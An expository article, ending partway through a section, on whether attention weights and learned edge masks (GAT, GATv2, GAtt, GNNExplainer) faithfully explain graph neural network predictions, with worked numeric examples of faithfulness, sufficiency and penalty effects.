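# Attention weights and sparsity penalties as explanations of graph neural networks

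## How a graph neural network computes, and what a faithful explanation is

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges that connect them. The nodes might be atoms and the edges chemical bonds, or the nodes might be people and the edges friendships. Researchers use GNNs for tasks such as searching for drugs and detecting fraud. Like most neural networks, GNNs are opaque, and researchers in a dedicated field now try to explain each prediction by marking the part of the graph that led to it.

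Two approaches are especially common. Some GNNs compute attention weights, which set how much each neighbour's message counts, and a reader can take those weights as a measure of importance. Other methods learn a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each edge, under penalties that keep the mask small and close to binary. Both approaches produce a picture of the graph with some edges dark and others pale. Whether the model relied on the dark edges is a separate question that needs to be stated carefully.

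### From node features to a prediction

Each node starts with a list of numbers, its features. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) compares explanation methods on benchmarks including Infection, where each node has two features that record whether it is infected or healthy. The task is node classification, in which the model labels every node. In Infection, the label depends on whether the node is infected, one or two steps downstream of an infected node, or further away. In graph classification, the model gives one label to a whole graph. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) uses MUTAG, a set of 188 chemical compounds, where each graph is a molecule and the label is whether it causes mutations.

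A GNN computes in layers. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, the paper behind the best-known masking method, break a layer into three steps. The model first computes a message along every edge from the current vectors of the two nodes. Each node then aggregates the messages from its neighbours, for example by adding them up. Finally the model combines the aggregate with the node's old vector to get its new one. In one line, for a node $v$ with neighbours $N(v)$:

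$$h_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\Big(h_v^{(l-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\big\{\mathrm{MSG}(h_v^{(l-1)}, h_u^{(l-1)}) : u \in N(v)\big\}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $l$, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is its feature vector. Training adjusts the weights inside these functions. After the last layer, a node classifier turns each node's vector into class probabilities. A graph classifier first pools all the node vectors into one by taking their mean, maximum or sum.

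With two layers, information from a neighbour's neighbour can reach a node, and edges start to repeat. Take three nodes in a row, w – u – v, and a two-layer GNN that predicts a label for v. In layer 2, v receives a message from u. That message depends on u's vector after layer 1, which already contains messages from w and from v. But v's own vector after layer 1 also goes into the update, and it contains an earlier message from u. Written out in full:

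```
v after layer 2
├── v after layer 1
│   ├── v's features
│   └── u's features      (message u→v)
└── u after layer 1       (message u→v)
    ├── u's features
    ├── v's features      (message v→u)
    └── w's features      (message w→u)
```

This is the computation tree of v, the unrolled record of every message that reaches v. The graph has one edge between u and v, but the tree contains the message u→v twice and v→u once. The same repetition occurs in real graphs. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows the tree for one target node in a trained two-layer model. A direct neighbour of the target appears three times in it, and the edge from that neighbour to the target appears twice. A node two steps away appears only at the bottom.

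Ying and colleagues point out that the tree, which they call the computation graph, contains everything the model uses for the prediction, so an explanation can ignore whatever lies outside it. An explanation that gives each edge one number has to combine several uses of the same edge, and these can differ. For example, a message might raise the score in one layer and lower it in another. Some methods therefore score each copy of an edge separately, layer by layer, but most report a single number.

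### Four neighbours, three explanations

A single layer is enough to show why "the explanation" of a prediction is ambiguous. Suppose a node has four neighbours, A, B, C and D, whose messages contribute +2, +0.5, 0 and −1 to the score of the node's class. The model adds these up to get 1.5, and the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns this score into a probability of about 0.82. The model predicts the class whenever the score is above 0, or equivalently when the probability is above one half. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) starts its analysis from a network of this kind.

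| Neighbour | Contribution | Score (probability) with this edge alone | Score (probability) without this edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 2 (0.88) | −0.5 (0.38) |
| B | +0.5 | 0.5 (0.62) | 1 (0.73) |
| C | 0 | 0 (0.50) | 1.5 (0.82) |
| D | −1 | −1 (0.27) | 2.5 (0.92) |

One possible explanation is the column of signed contributions. The contributions add up exactly to the score, and they show that D is evidence against the predicted class, because its message lowers that class's score. In this simple network, deleting an edge lowers the score by that edge's contribution.

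An explanation could instead identify edges that suffice for the prediction. A alone is enough, and so is B, although B contributes only a quarter as much as A. The full neighbourhood is trivially enough too, so methods that look for sufficient edges need some way to favour small sets.

Or the explanation could be the edges whose removal changes the answer. Only A qualifies.

So B suffices for the prediction, but deleting it changes only the model's confidence. D has the second-largest effect on the score but appears in neither of the last two explanations. If B contributed +2 instead, the total would be 3, either A or B would suffice, and no single deletion would change the answer. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proves that an explanation can suffice for a prediction even when deleting it leaves the prediction unchanged. Its example is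 a classifier that outputs "yes" when a graph contains at least one edge. In a graph with several edges, any one of them suffices, and deleting that one leaves the answer at "yes".

Sufficiency has a weak and a strict version. In the weak version, the model is given only the explanation, and B passes. In the strict version, which Azzolin and colleagues take from formal logic, the prediction must stay the same whichever edges are added back, up to the full graph. B fails this version because adding D lowers the score to −0.5. A passes because its score is +1 even in the worst case, when only D is added.

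An unsigned score between 0 and 1 can't represent all of this. If a method gives both C and D a 0, the reader can't tell that deleting C does nothing while deleting D raises the probability to 0.92.

Explanations are harder to check in networks with more layers and nonlinear functions, because deleting one edge can change how much the others contribute. Ying and colleagues mention tasks in which an edge matters only when another path completes a cycle with it. Neither the edge nor the path then has a fixed contribution of its own, so there is no single obvious set of signed contributions to compare an explanation with.

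### The vocabulary of explanation methods

A post-hoc explainer produces an explanation for a trained model's prediction without changing the model. In a self-explainable GNN, one part of the model selects a subgraph as the explanation, and another part, trained jointly with the first, predicts from that subgraph. The subgraph may not be the true explanation, even though the second part receives nothing else, because the first part has processed the whole graph and its choice of subgraph can pass on information that the subgraph itself doesn't contain.

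An edge mask gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies the message along that edge and is taken as the edge's importance. A mask value of 0.5 on A would turn its +2 into +1. A feature mask does the same for node features, with one number per feature dimension (for example, one for "infected" and one for "healthy"). A soft mask can have any values between 0 and 1. Applying a threshold turns it into a hard mask, which either keeps or drops each edge.

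### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed, while plausibility is how well it matches what people expect or what a dataset's designer planted. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard argument for keeping the two apart. People cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they already understood the model they would not need one. Comparing explanations with human-made answers doesn't measure faithfulness either, because those answers encode what the model *should* do. The paper also argues for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies the model, so someone can always find an input where it goes wrong, and such counterexamples don't settle whether a method is good enough to use. When a model with built-in explanations is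 called "inherently interpretable", the paper argues that this claim needs testing too.

Most researchers split faithfulness into two properties, sufficiency and necessity. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) defines them strictly. An explanation is sufficient if no change outside it alters the prediction, and necessary if every change inside it does. Nobody can try every change, so actual measures try only some, such as deleting edges at random or setting features to zero. The paper shows that, because of this choice, an explanation can score well on one measure and badly on another. Adding edges to an explanation also tends to make it more sufficient but less necessary.

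Plausibility is easier to measure, usually with the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen edge of the planted explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. Suppose A and B were the planted edges in the four-neighbour example, and a method gave A, B, C and D the scores 0.9, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. There are four pairs of a planted and an unplanted edge, and the planted edge scores higher in all of them except B and C, so the AUROC is 0.75.

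AUROC can also fall far below 0.5. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.22, computed over nodes, for a standard gradient-based method on one of two synthetic tasks. The method ranked the planted nodes mostly below the others. This could be because the method was wrong about the model or because the model really did rely on the rest of the graph, and the AUROC alone can't distinguish the two. The paper handles faithfulness separately, by building a model whose reported contributions add up exactly to its score. This is convincing when the contributions are the terms the model actually adds, but it would be a weak test of other methods, since anyone can choose numbers that add up to a given score.

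An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as an invented example shows. A chemist trains a GNN to recognise molecules that cause mutations. Nitro groups (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) are a well-known warning sign, but the harmful molecules in this training set are also bigger, and the GNN learns to count atoms. The chemist then runs an explainer that highlights nitro groups regardless of what the model computes. Its explanations look right, and its AUROC is 1 when the nitro groups are used as the planted explanation. But replacing a nitro group with three harmless atoms would not change the prediction, while adding a tail of ten carbon atoms would change a "safe" prediction to "harmful". A faithful explainer would give every atom the same score here, so its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

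An explainer can correctly report what an ordinary GNN uses and still be marked wrong. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, note that several patterns in a graph can each be enough to get the label right, and a trained GNN may have learned only one of them, or something else entirely. If the GNN doesn't use the planted pattern, marking an explainer down for missing it is a mistake. High accuracy doesn't rule this out if the GNN's shortcut also works on the test data.

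Except for synthetic graphs, the correct explanation is rarely known. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) gives this as the main reason faithfulness is much harder to establish than plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem for language models too, with proxy measures that rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

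There are four kinds of evidence about attention weights and masks. Mathematical analysis can prove what a score equals, but only for networks that meet its assumptions, often a single layer or no nonlinear functions. Synthetic graphs with a planted explanation show whether a method finds the planted pattern, but this is evidence about faithfulness only if the trained model uses that pattern. Removing or weakening edges tests the model directly, though the result depends on the changes chosen and needs a baseline. Christiansen and colleagues found that random subgraphs often did about as well as the explanations of self-explainable GNNs. Finally, explanations known to be false can test the measures of faithfulness themselves. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce such explanations. If a measure rates them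 highly, there is little reason to trust its other ratings.

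## What attention weights measure and how they are turned into edge scores

Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) introduced the graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that computes attention weights, in *Graph Attention Networks*. They hoped that people could learn about a model by studying these weights, as researchers had already done in machine translation. The idea is attractive because the model already computes the weights and uses them to make its prediction, so no separate explanation has to be produced afterwards. But the prediction also depends on the messages that the weights multiply, which the weights don't measure.

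### One GAT layer, step by step

The layer starts by multiplying every node's vector by a learned matrix $W$. The result, $Wh_u$, is the message that node $u$ sends. The layer then computes an attention score for each edge from the messages of the two nodes it connects:

$$e_{vu} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a^\top [\,Wh_v \,\|\, Wh_u\,]\big)$$

Here $v$ is the receiving node, $\|$ joins two vectors end to end, and $a$ is a learned vector. LeakyReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2.

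An attention score can be any number. To get attention weights, the layer applies the softmax function across each node's neighbours, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp(e_{vu})}{\sum_{k \in N(v)} \exp(e_{vk})}$$

A neighbour's weight therefore depends on the other neighbours' scores as well as its own. In a GAT, $N(v)$ includes $v$ itself, so each node also receives its own message along a self-loop. Finally, the layer multiplies each message by its weight, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

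$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)} \alpha_{vu}\, W h_u\Big)$$

Veličković and colleagues found that training was more stable when several of these computations, called heads, ran in parallel, each with its own $W$ and $a$. Hidden layers concatenate the heads' outputs, and the last layer averages them. A two-layer GAT with eight heads per layer produces 16 weights for every edge, so getting one number per edge requires combining them.

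### Static attention and the GATv2 fix

One half of the vector $a$ multiplies the receiver's message and the other half multiplies the sender's. The attention score is therefore $\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(p_v + s_u)$, where $p_v$ depends only on the receiver and $s_u$ only on the sender. In *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) showed that all nodes in the graph therefore share one ranking of senders, a serious restriction they call static attention. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so the neighbour with the largest $s_u$ gets the largest weight, whichever node is receiving.

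The receiver's term $p_v$ can make the weights more or less even, but it cannot change their order. Suppose two neighbours have $s_u$ values of 2 and 1. A receiver with $p_v = 0$ gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. For a receiver with $p_v = -3$, the sums $s_u + p_v$ are −1 and −2, which LeakyReLU shrinks to −0.2 and −0.4, and the weights become 0.55 and 0.45.

This means that, in a model of musical taste, a single GAT head can't both give more weight to rock fans when the receiver is a rock fan and give more weight to jazz fans when the receiver is a jazz fan.

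Brody and colleagues tested the restriction on an invented task called DictionaryLookup. Each graph has some "key" nodes, which carry a letter and a number, and an equal number of "query" nodes, which carry only a letter. Every query node is connected to every key node, and the model must predict the number that goes with each query node's letter. A GAT with one head failed to fit even the training graphs, whatever their size. A GAT with eight heads fit the training graphs but did poorly on new ones. Different heads can have different rankings, but each head still has only one.

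The fix, GATv2, changes the order of operations:

$$e_{vu} = a^\top\, \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W[\,h_v \,\|\, h_u\,]\big)$$

GATv2 applies LeakyReLU to a vector that combines sender and receiver before $a$ reduces that vector to one number, so the ranking of senders can now differ from receiver to receiver. With a single head, GATv2 predicted every node correctly in both the training and test graphs, even with 100 keys.

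In an ordinary GAT, a high weight may only mean that the sender ranks high for every node, not that it is especially relevant to the one receiving the message. GATv2 removes that problem, but its weights still multiply messages that the reader doesn't see.

### Equal weights, unequal contributions

The node from the earlier example has neighbours A, B, C and D, and we ignore its self-loop. If an attention layer gives each neighbour a weight of 0.25 and the messages are the single numbers 8, 2, 0 and −4, the contributions are again +2, +0.5, 0 and −1, which add up to 1.5.

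| Neighbour | Weight | Message | Contribution | Total with this message set to 0 | Total with this edge removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 8 | +2 | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| D | 0.25 | −4 | −1 | 2.5 | 3.33 |

Judged by attention, all four edges are equally important, although only A's removal changes the predicted class.

The last column differs from the one before it because the softmax redistributes a removed edge's weight among the remaining neighbours, which here get a third each. Without A, the total is (2 + 0 − 4)/3, or −0.67. Removing C raises the total from 1.5 to 2, even though C's message is zero, because C was taking up a quarter of the attention.

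A general formula makes this clearer. If the total is $S$, removing a neighbour with weight $\alpha$ and message $m$ changes it by

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(S - m)$$

So the effect of removing an edge depends on how far its message is from the current total. B's message of 2 is only slightly above the total of 1.5, so removing B lowers the total by just 0.17, a third of B's contribution. Removing a neighbour whose message was exactly 1.5 would not change the total, even if its weight were 0.9.

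Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, compare silencing a message with removing its edge. They prove that in the first layer of a model that sums weighted messages, the difference in results comes entirely from the remaining messages. When A is removed, for example, the other three weights each rise by 1/12. Their messages add up to −2, which accounts for the extra drop from −0.5 to −0.67. On a small graph with untrained networks, the choice between the two operations changed a GATv2 model's output by as much as 0.715, but made no difference in a network that adds up its messages without weighting them. Di Mauro and colleagues don't treat either operation as the correct one, and the choice depends on the question. Removing the edge shows what the model would predict if a friendship didn't exist, while silencing the message shows what it would predict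 if the friendship existed but passed on no information.

Shin and colleagues test attention with a third operation, which replaces the edge's attention score with zero before the softmax. They don't zero the weight after the softmax because the remaining weights would no longer add up to 1, which never happens when the model runs normally. However, zero is an ordinary attention score, so the operation as described weakens an edge only if its score was positive and strengthens it if its score was negative. If the scores of A, B, C and D were all zero, the operation would change nothing.

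### What a weight leaves out

An attention weight measures only the share that a message gets in the sum, not the size of the message. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), a paper on language models, proposes correcting for this by measuring the length of the message vector after multiplying it by its weight. For A, B, C and D this gives 2, 0.5, 0 and 1, which is much better than four equal numbers. But a length is never negative, so D looks like the second-strongest support for the class even though it is evidence against it.

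Real messages are vectors, which have no sign, so whether one raises or lowers a class's score depends on what the later layers do with it. One way to account for those layers is to multiply each weight by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. In the example, each weight's gradient is the message, so the products are +2, +0.5, 0 and −1, the exact contributions. In a deep network the products are no longer exact, because the gradient only describes small changes. Serrano and Smith tried this method on text classifiers in 2019, removing words in order of importance to see how soon the decision flipped. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), rankings that combined attention with its gradient identified the important words better than attention alone.

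A weight can't show which feature mattered either. The matrix $W$ mixes all of a node's features together before the model computes attention. A's message of 8 could be 9 from one feature and −1 from another, or 8 from a single feature, and the weight could be 0.25 in both cases. A feature might also affect the prediction only by changing the attention scores. Ying and colleagues raise this limitation when they present their own method, which learns a mask over features as well as one over edges. They also note that only some architectures use attention.

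Their other objection is that attention values are the same for predictions across all nodes. In one run of the model, each edge gets one weight per layer and head, whichever node's prediction someone wants to explain. With the three nodes in a row, w – u – v, u might give w's message a weight of 0.9 in layer 1, so that the message makes up a large share of u's new vector. If v then gives u a weight of only 0.05 in layer 2, very little of w's message reaches v. The edge from w to u may be crucial for the prediction at u and nearly irrelevant at v, but its layer-1 weight is 0.9 for both predictions. GATv2 has this problem too. Its rankings can vary with the node that receives a message directly, but the node whose prediction is being explained may be several steps away.

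### From many weights to one score per edge

The simplest way to combine the weights is to average them over layers and heads. Ying and colleagues used the layer average as their attention baseline, and Shin and colleagues describe it as the usual practice for comparing attention with other explanation methods.

The average can include weights that do not affect the prediction. In the w – u – v example, suppose the weight from w to u is 0.9 in layer 1 and 0.1 in layer 2, so the edge's score is 0.5. The layer-2 weight affects only u's final vector, which a two-layer model does not use to classify v, but it still lowers the edge's score from 0.9 to 0.5 when v is the target.

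Averaging over heads also loses information. If one head gives an edge a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5. But if the next layer uses mostly one head's output, the edge's real influence is closer to that head's weight.

Shin and colleagues designed a score called GAtt that follows the computation tree of the target node. It finds every occurrence of an edge in the tree, multiplies the edge's weight there by all the weights between that point and the target, and adds up the results. For an edge from node $i$ to node $j$, target $v$ and a model with $L$ layers, the formula is

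$$\phi^{v}_{i\to j} = \sum_{m=1}^{L}\ \sum_{\lambda \in \Lambda^m_v(i\to j)} \alpha[\lambda](1)\prod_{k=2}^{m}\alpha[\lambda](k)$$

Here $\Lambda^m_v(i\to j)$ is the set of paths in the tree that begin with this edge, have $m$ edges and end at $v$, and $\alpha[\lambda](k)$ is the attention weight on the $k$-th edge of path $\lambda$. If $m$ is 1, the product is empty and equals 1.

The paper's example is a two-layer GAT trained on the Infection benchmark. The target is node 27, and the edge comes from its neighbour, node 40. In layer 2 the edge has a weight of 0.25 and leads straight to the target, so it counts in full. In layer 1 it has a weight of 0.9, but the message then has to pass along node 27's self-loop in layer 2, which has a weight of 0.25. The score is

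$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.475$$

Simple averaging would give 0.575. Shin and colleagues also tried two variants. One sums the weights without multiplying along the path, which gives 1.15 here. The other multiplies along the path but averages over occurrences, which gives about 0.24. On three citation datasets, both variants tracked changes in the model's confidence less closely than the full formula.

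Nobody has to build the tree to compute GAtt. Let $A^{(l)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $j$ and column $i$ is the weight that $j$ gives to $i$ in layer $l$. Then

$$\phi^{v}_{i\to j} = \sum_{m=1}^{L}\big[A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(m+1)}\big]_{v,j}\,\big[A^{(m)}\big]_{j,i}$$

where the product of matrices is the identity matrix when $m = L$. Multiplying the matrices adds up all the paths from $j$ to $v$ at once.

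Unlike an average, this score depends on the target. For the edge from w to u, GAtt gives 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 when v is the target. When u is the target, the edge appears twice. If u's self-loop has a weight of 0.6 in layer 2, the score is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64. The average was 0.5 for both targets.

GAtt still leaves out the messages. In a one-layer model it equals the attention weight, so A, B, C and D would all get 0.25 again. Each node's weights add up to 1 in every layer, so the GAtt scores for a target, including self-loops, always add up to the number of layers. In a two-layer model they total 2 whether the model is almost certain of its prediction or close to undecided, and no edge can get a negative score. If the network had no nonlinear function between its layers, a starting node's exact contribution along one path would be the product of the weights on that path times the node's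 transformed features, but GAtt uses only the product of the weights.

Even so, GAtt did much better than averaging in Shin and colleagues' tests, with an AUROC above 0.95 for GATs on two synthetic datasets and far stronger correlations with changes in the model's confidence. Some of this advantage may come from the shape of the tree. Even with equal attention weights, GAtt would tend to score edges near the target above distant ones, and nearby edges usually do matter more. Running the formula with equal weights instead of learned ones would show how much the attention adds.

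El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, also multiply attention matrices, after averaging the heads in each layer. For a two-layer model, the product $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ gives a score for each pair of nodes instead of each edge. This suits graph transformers, related models in which a node may receive messages from any other node, connected or not. When such models could attend to any node, the strongest links in the combined matrix hardly overlapped with the edges of the input graph.

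They also compared these models with others whose attention favours nearby nodes. On datasets where connected nodes mostly belong to different classes, the two types reached similar accuracy with very different attention. The models that favoured nearby nodes gave most weight to each node's own message, while the unrestricted ones had a few "reference nodes" that received high attention from all the others. El and colleagues conclude that the models use different algorithms. This is plausible, but the attention patterns alone can't establish it, since models with different weights could also send different messages that compensate. El and colleagues warn that multiplying the matrices may miss nonlinear effects between layers and that merging heads and layers may oversimplify. They tested only models with at most two layers and two heads.

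### When attention can recognise same-class edges

In *Graph Attention Retrospective*, Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022) study when attention can pick out the useful edges. They use random graphs with $n$ nodes in two classes. Each node's features are a class average, $+\mu$ or $-\mu$, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two nodes are connected with probability $p$ if they are in the same class and $q$ if they are in different classes. A good attention layer should favour the informative edges, which are same-class edges when $p > q$ and cross-class edges when $q > p$.

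Attention can distinguish same-class edges from different-class edges when the class averages are far enough apart that $\|\mu\|$ grows faster than $\sigma\sqrt{\log n}$. Fountoulakis and colleagues construct a small two-layer network for computing attention scores and prove that, with probability approaching 1 in large graphs, it separates the two kinds of edge perfectly. If $p$ is at least as large as $q$, every same-class edge gets a weight close to $2/(np)$. A node has about $np/2$ neighbours of its own class, so the weight is spread evenly over them and almost none goes to the other neighbours. In this case, however, a linear classifier that uses only a node's own features also labels every node correctly, so the graph is not needed for classification.

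The original GAT can't separate the edges even here. Its score is a linear function followed by LeakyReLU. Same-class pairs are either both positive or both negative, and no linear function can be high for both kinds and low for both mixed pairs. This is the XOR problem, and it is also why one GAT head couldn't work for both the rock fans and the jazz fans. Two heads can each handle one class, but averaging them would hide what each head does.

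When the class averages are close together, no attention mechanism can reliably tell cross-class edges from same-class ones. If $\|\mu\| = \kappa\sigma$, any function that scores an edge from its two nodes' features misclassifies at least a fraction $2(1-\Phi(\kappa))^2$ of the cross-class edges, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is about 5% for $\kappa = 1$ and 19% for $\kappa = 0.5$. Fountoulakis and colleagues prove a stronger result for the original GAT with bounded parameters and a constant $\kappa$: almost every node gives at least 90% of its neighbours in each class a weight within a constant factor of an equal share. The attention layer then does roughly what plain averaging does. Its nearly even weights are accurate, but like the four weights of 0.25, they don't help identify the edges behind a prediction. Training can make attention less even, and *Evaluating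 and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) reports more faithful attention explanations from models trained with a penalty on spread-out attention.

The same two-layer scoring network can also label nodes correctly with different attention weights. With a large enough scaling factor, it concentrates attention on self-loops, so the model in effect ignores the graph and matches the best linear classifier on the features. Two models could therefore both label every node correctly, one by averaging over same-class neighbours and the other by looking only at the node itself. The proofs show that suitable parameters exist, and the simulations also use parameters set by hand, so neither shows whether training would find them. The theory also covers only two classes with Gaussian features, and it assumes that attention scores depend on the nodes' original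 features, as in a first layer.

Researchers on language models have argued over whether alternative weights like these disqualify attention as an explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights in text models often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. The same can happen on a graph. Giving A, B, C and D weights of 0, 0.75, 0.25 and 0 also produces a total of 1.5, although A now contributes nothing. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the finding about correlations but object that the alternative weights came from outside the model. They argue that because a model learns the parameters that compute its weights together with all its others, a fair test has to train a whole model that produces the alternative weights.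 They add that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. Both replies apply to GATs, because nothing in the four-neighbour example shows that a trained GAT would ever produce 0, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. But neither reply changes the fact that the weights leave out the messages, and *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) still describes a consensus that attention weights are unreliable as faithful attributions. Wiegreffe and Pinter also suggest two checks that can be used on GATs. These are retraining the model from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway, and retraining it with all the weights fixed to be equal. In their experiments, equal weights made little difference to accuracy on three of six text datasets. If a GAT does just as well with equal weights, there is little reason to read meaning into the learned ones.

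## How learned edge masks work and what the size and entropy penalties do to them

A learned edge mask multiplies the messages in a GNN and works with any GNN, whereas attention weights exist only in models with attention and leave out the messages. A post-hoc explainer learns the mask by freezing the trained model and adjusting the mask values until the masked model gives the predicted class a high probability. This alone doesn't make the explanation small, so explainers also use a size penalty to discourage large masks and an entropy penalty to discourage values that aren't close to 0 or 1. Researchers added these penalties to make explanations readable, but the penalties also affect which edges are in the explanation.

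### From mutual information to a loss function

GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a prediction is $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. It is 0 when the model is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely. Leaving node features aside, GNNExplainer looks for the subgraph $G_S$ that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

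$$\max_{G_S}\ MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the subgraph, so the task is to minimise the second, the entropy of the prediction when the model receives only $G_S$. A limit on the size of $G_S$ keeps the explanation compact.

Low entropy means that the model is confident, but not necessarily in the class that needs explaining. In the four-neighbour example, the contributions of A, B, C and D were +2, +0.5, 0 and −1. B alone gives the class a probability of 0.62, with an entropy of 0.66. D alone gives it a probability of 0.27, with an entropy of 0.58. By this criterion D is the better explanation, although with D alone the model predicts the other class. For users who want to know why the model predicted a particular class, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with the cross-entropy, $-\log P(\hat y \mid G_S)$, which is low only when the predicted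 class $\hat y$ has a high probability. Most software uses this version.

Trying every subgraph is infeasible, since a neighbourhood with 50 edges has about $10^{15}$ of them. GNNExplainer therefore treats the subgraph as random, with each edge $e$ present independently with probability $\omega_e$, and looks for the probabilities that give the lowest average loss. Computing this average would still require every subgraph, so GNNExplainer instead gives the model the average graph, in which every edge is present and the probabilities act as a soft mask, multiplying each edge's message by its $\omega_e$.

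Ying and colleagues justify this step with Jensen's inequality, which requires the loss to be a convex function of the graph. They acknowledge that for neural networks this assumption "does not hold". Even if it did, Jensen's inequality would make the new objective a lower bound on the old one, not an upper bound as they state, so minimising the new objective wouldn't guarantee that the old one is small. Suppose A is the only neighbour and its mask value is 0.5. The new objective uses a half-strength message, which gives a score of 1 and a loss of 0.31. The old objective uses a full message that is present half the time, which gives a loss of 0.13 or 0.69, averaging 0.41.

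So the derivation motivates the soft mask but doesn't prove that it finds the most informative subgraph. The argument for it is empirical: Ying and colleagues found that gradient descent often reached good explanations anyway. The two objectives agree when every mask value is 0 or 1, which is a reason to penalise values in between. With both penalties, the loss is

$$-\log P(\hat y \mid \omega)\;+\;\alpha\sum_{e}\omega_e\;-\;\frac{\beta}{|E|}\sum_{e}\big[\omega_e\log\omega_e+(1-\omega_e)\log(1-\omega_e)\big]$$

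where $|E|$ is the number of edges. The second term is the size penalty, with weight $\alpha$. The third is the entropy penalty, with weight $\beta$, which is largest when a mask value is one half. This is the entropy of the mask, not of the prediction. PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, sets $\alpha$ to 0.005 and $\beta$ to 1 by default. Ying and colleagues used the same size weight and added a further term based on the graph's Laplacian matrix.

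Each mask value is the sigmoid of a free parameter, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and the starting values average one half. After 100 to 300 training steps, Ying and colleagues applied a threshold to get an explanation of roughly a chosen size. They chose a size of 10 for real datasets and the size of the planted explanation for synthetic ones. The user therefore partly decides how many edges are highlighted in the final picture.

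### The size penalty on four neighbours

The four-neighbour example shows what the size penalty does when there is no entropy penalty. The model adds up the messages, so the masked score is $\sum_e \omega_e c_e$, where $c_e$ is the contribution of edge $e$. Let $p$ be the probability of the predicted class under the current mask. The derivative of the loss with respect to one mask value is

$$-(1-p)\,c_e+\alpha$$

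Gradient descent raises the mask value when this derivative is negative, so an edge is kept in full if $(1-p)c_e$ exceeds $\alpha$, where $p$ is the probability under the final mask.

| Size weight α | A (+2) | B (+0.5) | C (0) | D (−1) | Probability under the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | starting value | 0 | 0.92 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
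| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

Every row uses the same model with a different penalty weight. At 0.005 the explanation is A and B, and at 0.1 it is only A. C's message is zero, so without a size penalty its mask value stays at its random starting point, and an irrelevant edge can look half important. Any positive weight moves C's mask value to 0, where D's already is, so the mask gives the same score to C, which has no effect, and D, which lowers the class's score.

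The masked model also gives the predicted class a higher probability than the original does, 0.92 instead of 0.82. Raising this probability lowers the loss, so removing evidence against the class does too.

The same penalty weight can also affect models differently when they differ only in confidence. If every contribution were five times larger, A and B would contribute +10 and +2.5. At the default weight of 0.005, B's mask value would fall to 0 and A's would settle at 0.76. B would still contribute a quarter as much as A, but the model would be so confident without B's message that adding it would barely reduce the loss.

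### What the entropy penalty adds

He and Mishne derive the gradient of each penalty for a single mask value. The size penalty adds a constant $\alpha$, whatever the edge and its current value. The entropy penalty adds

$$-\frac{\beta}{|E|}\log\frac{\omega_e}{1-\omega_e}$$

The gradient of the entropy penalty is zero when a mask value is one half. The penalty pushes values above one half towards 1 and values below one half towards 0.

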